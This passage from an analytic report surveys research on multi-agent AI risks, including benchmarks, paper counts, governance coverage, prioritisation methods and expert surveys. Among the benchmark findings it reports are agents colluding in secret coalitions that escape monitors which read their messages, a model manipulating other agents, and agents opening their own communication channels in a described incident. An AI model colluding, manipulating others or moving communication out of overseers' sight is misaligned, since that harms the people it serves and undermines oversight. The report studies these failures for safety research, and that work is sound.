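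All these figures describe lists of risks, not research on them. Slattery and colleagues exclude documents that deal with only one category of risk, so dozens of specialist papers on collusion could appear without changing the 7%. The figure is best read as measuring how often people who write general lists of AI risks think of interaction between systems.

### Nine benchmarks and no test of conflict

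Coverage looks very different in benchmarks. Li and colleagues searched for benchmarks between January and March 2026 and included only those that explicitly measure safety, security or alignment in agents that can act, for example by using tools. The first author judged which risks each benchmark mainly tests. Nine of the 40 mainly test multi-agent risks, more than for any other category, and Li and colleagues rate this coverage "High".

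The rating doesn't exactly follow the number of main benchmarks. Tool misuse and prompt injection have five each, yet tool misuse is rated "High" and prompt injection "Moderate". The subjects of the nine benchmarks are more informative than the rating, so the table groups the benchmarks by main subject and gives one finding from each group.

| Main subject | Benchmarks | A finding |
|---|---|---|
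| Collusion | ColludeBench, Colosseum, MultiAgentFraudBench | Collusion roughly doubled the success of simulated fraud |
| Leaks of private information | AgentLeak, MAGPIE | Checking only the final outputs missed 41.7% of violations |
| Spread of dangerous behaviour | PsySafe | Agents followed others that researchers had given harmful personality traits |
| Attacks on groups of agents | BAD-ACTS, SafeAgents, TAMAS | Attacks through one compromised agent succeeded 3% to 53% of the time |

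A third of the benchmarks are mainly about collusion, and TAMAS also includes colluding agents among its six attack types. Most of the rest concern attacks or leaks. Li and colleagues note that none tests cascading failures, in which one agent's error spreads to others.

None of the nine appears to test conflict either. Li and colleagues' definition of multi-agent risks includes collusion, cascades, leaks, emergent harm and miscoordination, but not conflict. MAGPIE comes closest, with 200 tasks in which agents work together while each tries to keep some information private. Gemini 2.5 Pro manipulated other agents in 38.2% of cases. But the benchmark measures leaks and manipulation, so two agents would pass if they kept every secret and told no lies, even if they failed to reach a deal that both their principals wanted.

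The definition includes miscoordination, but none of the nine seems to be about it. Under Hammond and colleagues' classification, there are therefore three benchmarks for collusion and none for miscoordination or conflict.

This supports the prediction about broad categories. Under Shah and colleagues' scheme, tests with a human attacker would count as misuse. The work left under structural risks would include some of the work on collusion, and the total would not show that conflict was missing.

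Filling the gap may not require entirely new methods. Colosseum gives agents shared tasks, such as allocating hospital resources, and some of the agents secretly form a coalition. It found that using a language model to read the agents' messages was not enough to detect collusion reliably, and that it was also necessary to measure regret, which is how far the result falls short of the best one available. Hammond and colleagues describe miscoordination by a similar shortfall. When agents have different principals, a related measure could show how much is lost through conflict, although someone would have to decide how to weigh one principal's loss against another's.

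#### How much the tests can show

All nine benchmarks run in sandboxes (isolated test environments) and give agents only a fixed set of tools. Only two had passed peer review. Six measure safety without measuring whether the agents do anything useful. This is a particular problem for tests of groups. Agents that refuse to communicate would look safe, because they can't leak secrets or collude in messages, but they would be useless for any task that requires cooperation.

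Choosing models that do well on their own may not remove the need for multi-agent tests. SafeAgents reports that, on one set of harmful coding tasks, attacks succeeded 62.5% of the time against a single agent and 83.7% of the time against a group with a central coordinator.

Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four single-agent benchmarks covering misuse, prompt injection and misalignment, then compared the safety rankings. Agreement between the rankings was 0.10 on a scale from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), which is no better than chance. Grok 4.20 was the least safe model on the misuse benchmark and the safest on one of the two prompt injection benchmarks. If a good result on one single-agent risk does so little to predict results on another, it is unlikely to predict much about how a model behaves in a group.

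### Few papers, few realistic tests, few people responsible

When the Cooperative AI Foundation announced Hammond and colleagues' report in 2025, it said that most research and policy discussion focused on single agents or less advanced AI. Whether multi-agent risks are still neglected depends on whether one counts papers about them, evaluations of systems in actual use, or people whose job is to prevent them.

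A topic can lack a main benchmark and still be widely studied. Robustness, broadly a system's ability to keep working properly under unusual conditions, has no main benchmark among Li and colleagues' 40. Yet Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) found in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* that about a fifth of the papers in the largest group they studied address robustness and resistance to attacks. This is partly because the two works use the word differently. Li and colleagues use it for problems such as an agent acting on something it has made up, while much of the older research is about image classifiers or game-playing systems that fail on unfamiliar inputs.

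#### Papers

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh collected 3,555 papers published up to July 2025, about half from AI safety and half from AI ethics. They found that 95.4% of the papers barely engage with the other field, and used a language model to sort the themes in the remaining 163. The rarest of the 15 themes, discussed in only six papers, was that making each AI system safe doesn't make a group of them safe. This theme includes collusion, correlated failures and failures of coordination.

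The six papers are about 4% of the 163 that engage with both fields. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh did not look for this theme in the rest of the 3,555 papers, and they say that collusion between agents is mostly a concern of AI safety papers. Many papers on the subject may therefore be among those that never mention AI ethics. They also did not check the model's sorting of themes against an independent human judgement.

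The count is still useful for comparing themes within the same 163 papers. About two dozen of them (13% to 16%) discuss how racing makes safety a collective problem for developers and states. That is about four times as many as discuss the collective safety of the AI systems themselves. This fits the prediction about the four-source list, which has a category for competition between the makers of AI systems but not for the collective safety of the systems.

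#### Realistic tests

Only five of the 40 benchmarks use a live environment or an isolated one where agents can run real tools, and none of the five is among the nine multi-agent benchmarks. If one picked nine of the 40 at random, the chance of getting none of those five would be about 26%. The lack of realistic multi-agent tests is a weakness, but it gives little reason to think that multi-agent risks are tested less realistically than other risks.

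The weakness may still matter more for groups of agents. In the Hugging Face incident, agents that were supposed to work alone found their own way to communicate. A test with a fixed set of tools and a fixed message channel probably wouldn't reveal this.

#### People responsible

Governance documents give a rough idea of whether anyone has been assigned to handle a risk. The MIT AI Risk Initiative used a language model to rate how well the repository's subdomains were covered by documents in AGORA, a dataset of AI governance documents run by a Georgetown University research group. Multi-agent risks were among the five subdomains covered by the fewest documents, along with AI welfare and concentration of power. Security vulnerabilities and governance failure were among the most covered.

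This evidence is indirect, because a document can mention a risk without making anyone responsible for it, but it fits the prediction from the accountability tree. When agents from several companies fail together, each company may be able to show that its own agent passed its safety tests. The Singapore Consensus proposes that deployers test agents together, which would make someone responsible for checking the combination.

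#### How well the claim holds up

The claim that these risks are understudied is most accurate for general lists of risks and for governance documents. It no longer fits the number of benchmarks, since multi-agent risks now have more than any other category. Eight of these nine benchmarks date from 2025 or 2026, so the claim was probably more accurate when Hammond and colleagues published their report. But the new benchmarks mainly test for collusion, leaks and attacks. It would be more precise to say that few safety benchmarks test miscoordination or conflict, and that few governance documents deal with any multi-agent risk.

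Counts of papers and benchmarks also leave out funding. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh do not examine it, although they suspect it influences the divisions between the two fields. One well-funded team might do more than ten part-time projects, and a new funding programme can take years to produce publications.

### When an empty category is not a gap

A category may contain little research because the risk is small. Suppose 50 people work on a risk with an expected harm of 100, and one person works on a risk with an expected harm of 2. Both risks have one researcher for every 2 units of expected harm, so the second is no more neglected than the first, at least if an extra researcher would make equal progress on either.

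The counts above cannot be used to answer this objection. Slattery and colleagues did not record how likely or severe the risks in their database are, and they call for research on both. Li and colleagues count benchmarks, not expected harm. Estimates of severity have to come from other sources, such as expert surveys.

A risk can also grow faster than the research on it. Conflict between agents with different principals can't do much damage while few people let agents negotiate for them. A low count of studies might be reasonable now but become a serious gap once companies give such agents control of large contracts. Good tests take time to develop, which is a reason to start before the harm is large, but this argument depends on a forecast of how people will use agents.

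A category may also look empty because relevant work is labelled differently. GovSim, the simulation in which language models share a fishing lake, measures conflict in Hammond and colleagues' sense, and Cemri and colleagues' collection of teamwork failures includes cases of miscoordination, but neither is among Li and colleagues' 40 benchmarks. Li and colleagues leave out tests that measure only how well agents perform, which can easily exclude research on cooperation. A lack of safety benchmarks for conflict and miscoordination therefore doesn't mean that nobody has measured them.

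Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh include "multi-agent goal conflicts" in their list of safety risks, but file them under a category for AI systems that pursue goals their designers didn't intend. As an example, they cite a paper on competition between human and AI content creators, where the AI may be doing just what its designers want. Someone who counted papers by these categories would record work on conflict as work on misalignment, and might conclude that nobody studies conflict between well-aligned agents.

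Searching for "multi-agent" would not solve this. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh note that safety researchers often call a person working with an AI system a multi-agent system, so the search would return many papers about only one AI. It would also miss studies in which economists examine pricing software without using the term. Searching for descriptions of the situation, such as sellers setting prices or agents dividing a shared resource, and then checking what each study measured would work better.

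If such a search finds a lot of work, safety researchers may not know about it, and a good review could help more than another experiment. Differences in naming explain the shortage of governance documents less convincingly. A general security rule might already cover an attack that spreads from one agent to another, but it is harder to think of an existing rule that would require anyone to check how two companies' agents behave together.

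## Failure modes or risk factors as the unit for setting priorities

To go beyond counting papers and tests, a funder has to estimate how much harm more work could prevent. It could make these estimates for the three failure modes or the seven risk factors that Hammond and colleagues identify. For example, it could ask how much harm conflict will do, or how much harm would disappear if agents could trust one another's promises.

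### Two ways to calculate a priority

People usually rank failure modes by expected loss, which is probability times severity. If $p_i$ is the probability of failure $i$ over some period and $s_i$ is the harm it would do, the total expected loss is

$$L = \sum_i p_i s_i$$

and the failure with the largest $p_i s_i$ comes first. According to *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, ISO 31000, an international standard for risk management, recommends ranking risks this way and then dividing effort in proportion to expected harm.

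This doesn't work for a risk factor, which has no severity of its own. Information asymmetry does no harm until it contributes to some failure. But one can ask how much the total changes when the factor does. If the factor moves from level $f$ to level $f'$, the saving is

$$\Delta L = L(f) - L(f')$$

The saving covers every failure that the factor affects, and it shrinks if the change makes some of them more likely.

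In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposes a related measure, which is the total existential risk with a factor at its maximum minus the total with that factor at its minimum. One of his examples of such a factor is war between great powers. Such a war could lead countries to build more dangerous weapons and stop cooperating against other threats, even if it did not threaten humanity's survival directly.

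Ord's measure shows how much a factor matters, but not how much anyone can change it. Suppose the expected loss is 100 if agents can't trust each other at all and 20 if they trust each other perfectly. Trust then scores 80, even if the best available research programme would only reduce the loss from 60 to 55. The measure can also understate a factor whose middle values are the worst, as with the partly specified roles described earlier.

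Engineers who analyse failure modes often use a score instead of an estimated loss. They rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, frequency and difficulty of detection, then multiply the three ratings. The detection rating is useful for risks such as collusion, which can do more damage the longer it stays hidden.

However, multiplying the ratings can rank a nuisance above a failure that kills people. A deadly failure with ratings of 10, 2 and 2 scores 40, while a nuisance with ratings of 3, 4 and 4 scores 48. The ratings only put failures in order, so a failure with an occurrence rating of 4 happens more often than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as often, and a product of such ratings has no clear meaning. The scores are also unevenly spread, and only 120 of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 can occur. In 2019, the American and German car industries replaced the score in their joint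 handbook with a table that puts severity first.

### An invented example

The numbers in this example are invented and serve only to show how the two calculations can disagree. Severity is in arbitrary units.

| Failure mode | Probability | Severity | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miscoordination | 10% | 1 | 0.10 |
| Conflict | 2% | 20 | 0.40 |
| Collusion | 4% | 5 | 0.20 |
| Total | | | 0.70 |

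Conflict is the least likely failure but accounts for 57% of the expected loss, so a funder who ranked by failure mode would start with conflict. Suppose the funder can afford one of three programmes. The first halves the probability of conflict and affects nothing else. The second acts on a factor that all three failures share and cuts each by 35%. The third makes agents more transparent to one another, which cuts miscoordination by 40% and conflict by 30% but raises collusion by 20%.

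| Programme | Saved from miscoordination | Saved from conflict | Saved from collusion | Total saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halve conflict | 0 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Reduce a shared factor | 0.035 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.245 |
| Increase transparency | 0.04 | 0.12 | −0.04 | 0.12 |

The shared factor is the best target, although working on it reduces conflict less than the first programme does. Working on it is better than halving conflict as long as it cuts all three failures by more than about 29%. If conflict's severity were 35 instead of 20, the first two programmes would each save 0.35, and above that it would be better to work on conflict directly. If the second programme cost twice as much as the first, it would save less per dollar.

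Transparency reduces two of the failures by a combined 0.16, but it also increases collusion by 20%, which cancels a quarter of that reduction. If collusion rose by 80% instead, the programme would have no net benefit. A factor is therefore a better target when changing it moves several failures in the same direction, and one has to look at the failure modes separately to find out whether it does.

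Real interventions can also have both good and bad effects. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes free-form communication as essential for agents to handle a wide range of tasks, but also as a means of secret collusion and coordinated attacks. Similarly, Hammond and colleagues note that an agent that can commit itself to a course of action can use this ability to make threats, but also to defend itself against them, much as a government might refuse to negotiate with terrorists. A funder who aimed only to improve agents' ability to make commitments wouldn't know whether extortion would rise or fall.

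### What failure modes are good for

A failure mode is something that goes wrong, so people can count how often it happens and set a limit. For example, a city could require that delivery robots block each other no more than once in 10,000 encounters, then check the records. It is hard to imagine a similar limit on information asymmetry. Some asymmetry is even desirable, since someone whose agent is negotiating a salary doesn't want it to reveal the lowest offer they would accept.

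Failure modes can also change in different ways as AI systems become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to become less of a problem as systems get better at communicating and reasoning about one another. Agents with the same goal have reason to use these abilities to work together. In conflict and collusion, by contrast, the agents' goals are at odds with the outcome people want, so Hammond and colleagues warn that more capable agents may make these problems worse.

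If they are right, today's losses are a poor guide for choosing research that will take years to produce results. Suppose that over five years the probability of miscoordination in the example halves while the probabilities of conflict and collusion double. The total rises from 0.70 to 1.25, and miscoordination's share falls from 14% to 4%. Ranking by risk factor could hide this shift, because the same factors can contribute to all three failures.

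### Whether better models coordinate better

The evidence so far supports only part of this prediction. Miscoordination hasn't disappeared, since agents still coordinated badly in the failed debates that Pitre and colleagues analysed and in the Hugging Face attack, but these cases don't show whether it has become less common.

Hammond and colleagues don't expect miscoordination to vanish, because it could persist where agents have to decide in a split second or where communication takes too many resources. They therefore think the most important research is on situations where complexity, delays or privacy keep agents from making full use of their ability to share information. The miscoordination that remains might be rarer but more dangerous, since it could affect the split-second decisions that self-driving cars often have to make.

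The results on conflict are mixed. The newer models in Rehm's fishery preserved the lake more often than the older ones did in the original simulation. This doesn't suggest that conflict is getting worse, although the comparison is weak because the rules differed. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* suggests that better reasoning may help agents identify the safe limit without giving them a reason to respect it.

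There are also theoretical reasons to expect capable AI to prevent some conflicts. Hammond and colleagues say that AI systems could search through more possible agreements than people can, monitor whether the parties keep them, or act as mediators. But the selfish incentives behind a conflict also lead people to adopt AI to gain an advantage over their rivals. Hammond and colleagues compare this to adults, who can stop children from fighting but still have conflicts of their own. Which effect is stronger probably depends on what people use the systems for, so there may be no general trend in conflict.

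Collusion fits the prediction best. The language models of 2023 probably could not have carried out anything like the Hugging Face attack. But that was one incident, and nobody ran the same test with weaker models. And if the simple pricing programs at German petrol stations were really colluding, some collusion does not require advanced AI.

A falling failure rate doesn't guarantee less harm, because people will use capable agents more. If better models reduced the share of encounters that end in miscoordination from 10% to 2%, but companies deployed agents in ten times as many encounters, the number of failures would double. A good test of the prediction would therefore need both the failure rate and the number of encounters. Researchers could measure the rate by running the same driving, fishing and pricing experiments on several generations of models, and companies could report how often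 their agents deal with other agents.

### What risk factors are good for

A developer who is told to prevent conflict still doesn't know what to change. But a developer who learns that two agents failed to reach a deal because neither could verify the other's promises can build a way to verify them. Chin similarly distinguishes two methods of analysis. Describing a risk by general features, such as whether it involves one agent or several, helps to find measures that apply to many risks, while mapping the steps from a particular hazard to a particular harm helps to find measures for that scenario. When several agents are involved, Chin suggests mapping which agents interact, building infrastructure for them, and modelling the threats to the whole system.

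Risk factors also cover failures that fit none of the three failure modes, such as the flash crash. Suppose the invented example also includes cascading errors, with a probability of 3% and a severity of 10. They add 0.30 to the expected loss, which brings the total to 1.00. A programme that makes networks of agents sturdier might halve these cascades and reduce conflict by 10%. This would lower the expected loss by 0.19, almost as much as halving conflict. A funder who counted only the three failure modes would credit the programme with a reduction of 0.04 and probably turn it down.

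Adding cascades to the list of failure modes could fix this, but someone would have to notice every such failure in advance. A funder who instead asks what would happen if one agent's errors spread to others may find failures that nobody has listed.

### Why shares of risk factors don't add up

Even if the risk factors didn't overlap, their effects would not add up. Suppose that improving trust would halve the expected loss of 0.70, and that reducing information asymmetry would also halve it. Either programme alone would cut the loss by 0.35. If each halves whatever loss is left, the two together would cut it by 0.525, because the second would halve only the remaining 0.35. Attributing half of the risk to each factor would wrongly imply that the two programmes together could eliminate it.

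People also disagree about how to attribute risk to a factor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes forecasters who disagreed about how much of the world's catastrophic risk comes from AI. Some found it hard to imagine a catastrophe without any AI involvement. Others rejected the idea that AI is involved in everything and treated the main non-AI dangers as substantial risks of their own. If an AI adviser misjudged a crisis and two countries went to war, the first group might count the war as AI risk, while the second might count it as an ordinary risk of war. More data would not settle this disagreement, because it is about what to count as AI risk.

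The risk factors are also hard to measure. Emergent agency has no unit, for example, so nobody can say what a 10% reduction in it would mean. Specific interventions are usually easier to measure. *Institutional AI* measured how much published rules and penalties reduced collusion between simulated sellers. That result is the kind of estimate the calculation needs, at least for one failure in one simulated market. But it doesn't isolate any single risk factor, since rules with penalties may change how far the agents trust each other as well as what each gains from cheating. Measuring an intervention can also take more data than researchers have, as in Rehm's inconclusive test of letting fishing agents vote on laws.

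Failure modes are hard to rank too, because their probabilities and severities are mostly guesswork and their labels are often open to dispute. But one can at least do a simple check afterwards by counting how many deals fell through or how often prices rose.

Recording causes and failures separately would help with both calculations. *AgentDoG* already does this, but its list of sources would need a separate entry for other agents to cover multi-agent systems. The current sources are the user, the environment that an agent observes, the agent's tools and its own reasoning.

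### What institutions use

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI models uses both units and keeps them apart. Chin lists its four specified systemic risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks
- loss of control
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation

Developers who sign the code have to decide how much of each systemic risk is acceptable. The code separately lists sources of systemic risk, which include what a model can do, what it tends to do, and the tools and access it has. The listed tendencies include collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems.

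The code thus treats Hammond and colleagues' three failure modes as sources of risk. The two approaches can be compatible, because collusion between agents can be both a failure of the group and a cause of humans losing control. But the code's approach affects priorities. Under the code, a developer should consider collusion when it could lead to one of the systemic risks. Collusion that only raises petrol prices would probably get much less attention.

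AI companies' safety frameworks rely mainly on capabilities. Chin notes that they generally include tests of certain capabilities, and that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, lists three areas of consensus: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; advanced cyber threats; and advanced autonomous behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework covered similar areas and added harmful manipulation. Before Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, its thresholds concerned weapons and automated AI research.

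These thresholds are closer to risk factors than to failure modes. A model that can explain how to make a pathogen has not failed, but it makes a catastrophe more likely. Chin calls such capabilities hazards, or potential sources of harm, and admits that distinguishing a hazard from other sources of risk is partly subjective. The companies name each capability after the harm it could cause, which gives them some of the advantages of both units. They can test for the capability before release, and the name makes clear why it matters.

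None of those 2025 frameworks had a threshold for miscoordination, conflict or collusion. A developer that follows one could still catch some multi-agent dangers indirectly, since agents need hacking skills to break into a company together. But if a group can do things that none of its members can do alone, testing one model at a time may wrongly place the group below a threshold.

Research programmes divide the work in yet other ways. In *Multi-Agent Security*, the Cooperative AI Foundation invites funding proposals in an area named after one of the seven risk factors, and says that this work will often overlap somewhat with its other areas. Categories also overlap in Hammond and colleagues' research agenda. They list "establishing trust" as a research direction under conflict and "commitment and trust" as a risk factor, so a project on verifiable promises could go under either.

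*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* organizes research by stage of work rather than by failure mode or risk factor, with chapters on assessing risks and on developing trustworthy systems. This is convenient for researchers, who tend to specialize in one kind of work, but it doesn't settle which failure or factor an evaluation team should study first.

### What experts rank highly

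Two expert surveys give rather different impressions of how important multi-agent work is. For *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of technical research on the reliability and security of AI, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. For importance, they rated from 1 to 5 how strongly they agreed that solving an area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm, defined as more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage. For tractability, they rated whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. O'Brien and colleagues then multiplied each area's average ratings for importance and tractability.

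The table shows the highly ranked areas that concern interactions between agents. Where it gives two rater counts, the first is for importance and the second for tractability.

| Rank of 105 | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Product | Raters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | Multi-agent metrics and evaluations | 4.43 | 4.14 | 18.35 | 7 |
| 8 | Multi-agent security | 4.57 | 4.00 | 18.29 | 7, 6 |
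| 11 | Safety and emergent functionality | 4.57 | 3.86 | 17.63 | 7 |
| 16 | Transparency, information asymmetries and communication protocols | 4.00 | 4.25 | 17.00 | 5, 4 |
| 17 | Collusion and emergent collective behaviour | 4.43 | 3.80 | 16.83 | 7, 5 |
| 18 | Network effects and destabilizing dynamics | 4.33 | 3.83 | 16.61 | 6 |

Every area in the survey's multi-agent category reached the top 30, which was true of only one other category. O'Brien and colleagues take this as a sign of growing concern about multi-agent systems and recommend that funders pay for places to test them.

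The exact ranks mean little, because so few people rated each area. If one of the six people who judged the tractability of multi-agent security had given it one point less, it would have fallen from 8th to 11th. Respondents chose the categories they knew and then rated the areas within them, so mostly the same few people probably rated all the multi-agent areas, and the six high ranks are not separate pieces of evidence. Specialists may also think more highly of their own field. O'Brien and colleagues could not check for this bias because the survey was anonymous, and they describe the results as directional.

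They measured something close to the second calculation, since importance and tractability together suggest how much harm a programme could prevent. But multiplying ratings has the same weakness as the engineers' score. Access control for AI models got 4.75 for importance, one of the highest ratings, but only 2.75 for tractability, and ranked 44th. It might rank much higher for a funder with $500 million and ten years. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities* instead lists importance and cost-effectiveness separately. The cost-effective priorities tend to be foundational work such as shared resources and assessment protocols, while many of the most important ones are among the hardest to carry out.

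The survey can't show whether failure modes or risk factors are the better unit for setting priorities, because its areas include both. Collusion is a failure mode, while information asymmetries, network effects and multi-agent security are risk factors. No area in the table is named after conflict or miscoordination, so someone using the ranking to choose between the three failure modes would find only collusion.

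The other survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked about risks instead of research. Between September and November 2025, 272 experts took part in up to three rounds, seeing one another's anonymous answers and reasons between rounds. They rated only the risks they knew about from the 24 kinds in the AI Risk Repository, so between 34 and 163 experts rated each one. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm by 2030, from negligible to catastrophic, with catastrophic meaning, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses.

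Multi-agent risks were not among the five most severe risks in this survey, or among the five whose probability of catastrophe stayed above 10% when the experts assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective measures. The two surveys don't necessarily contradict each other, because a risk can be less severe than others but easier to reduce. The 2026 study did not include a question about how easy any risk is to reduce, and its threshold for deaths was 10,000 times higher than the 2025 survey's.

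The breadth of the category also makes its rating hard to interpret. An expert who worried a lot about collusion but little about the rest might have given it a moderate rating. Even from a precise average, a funder could not tell which failure mode or risk factor to work on.

The study also shows why one shouldn't add up such probabilities. The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe by 2030 without additional measures. The probabilities for the five most severe risks add up to about 90%, and those for all 24 to at least 250%, which would mean about two and a half expected catastrophes if each risk were a separate event. But the list includes competition between developers, dangerous capabilities and cyberattacks, and a single disaster could involve all three. The study did not assess the probability of at least one catastrophe.

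The result for competition is still useful if one treats competition as a risk factor. With practical measures, the experts' estimate of the chance of catastrophe from competition fell from 16.6% to 7%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities started higher and fell by about the same number of points, from 21.5% to 12%. This might mean that experts consider races between developers easier to mitigate. However, the estimates without additional measures have wide margins of error (12.0% to 21.6% for competition), partly different groups of experts rated the two risks, and each expert had to imagine what the practical measures would be.
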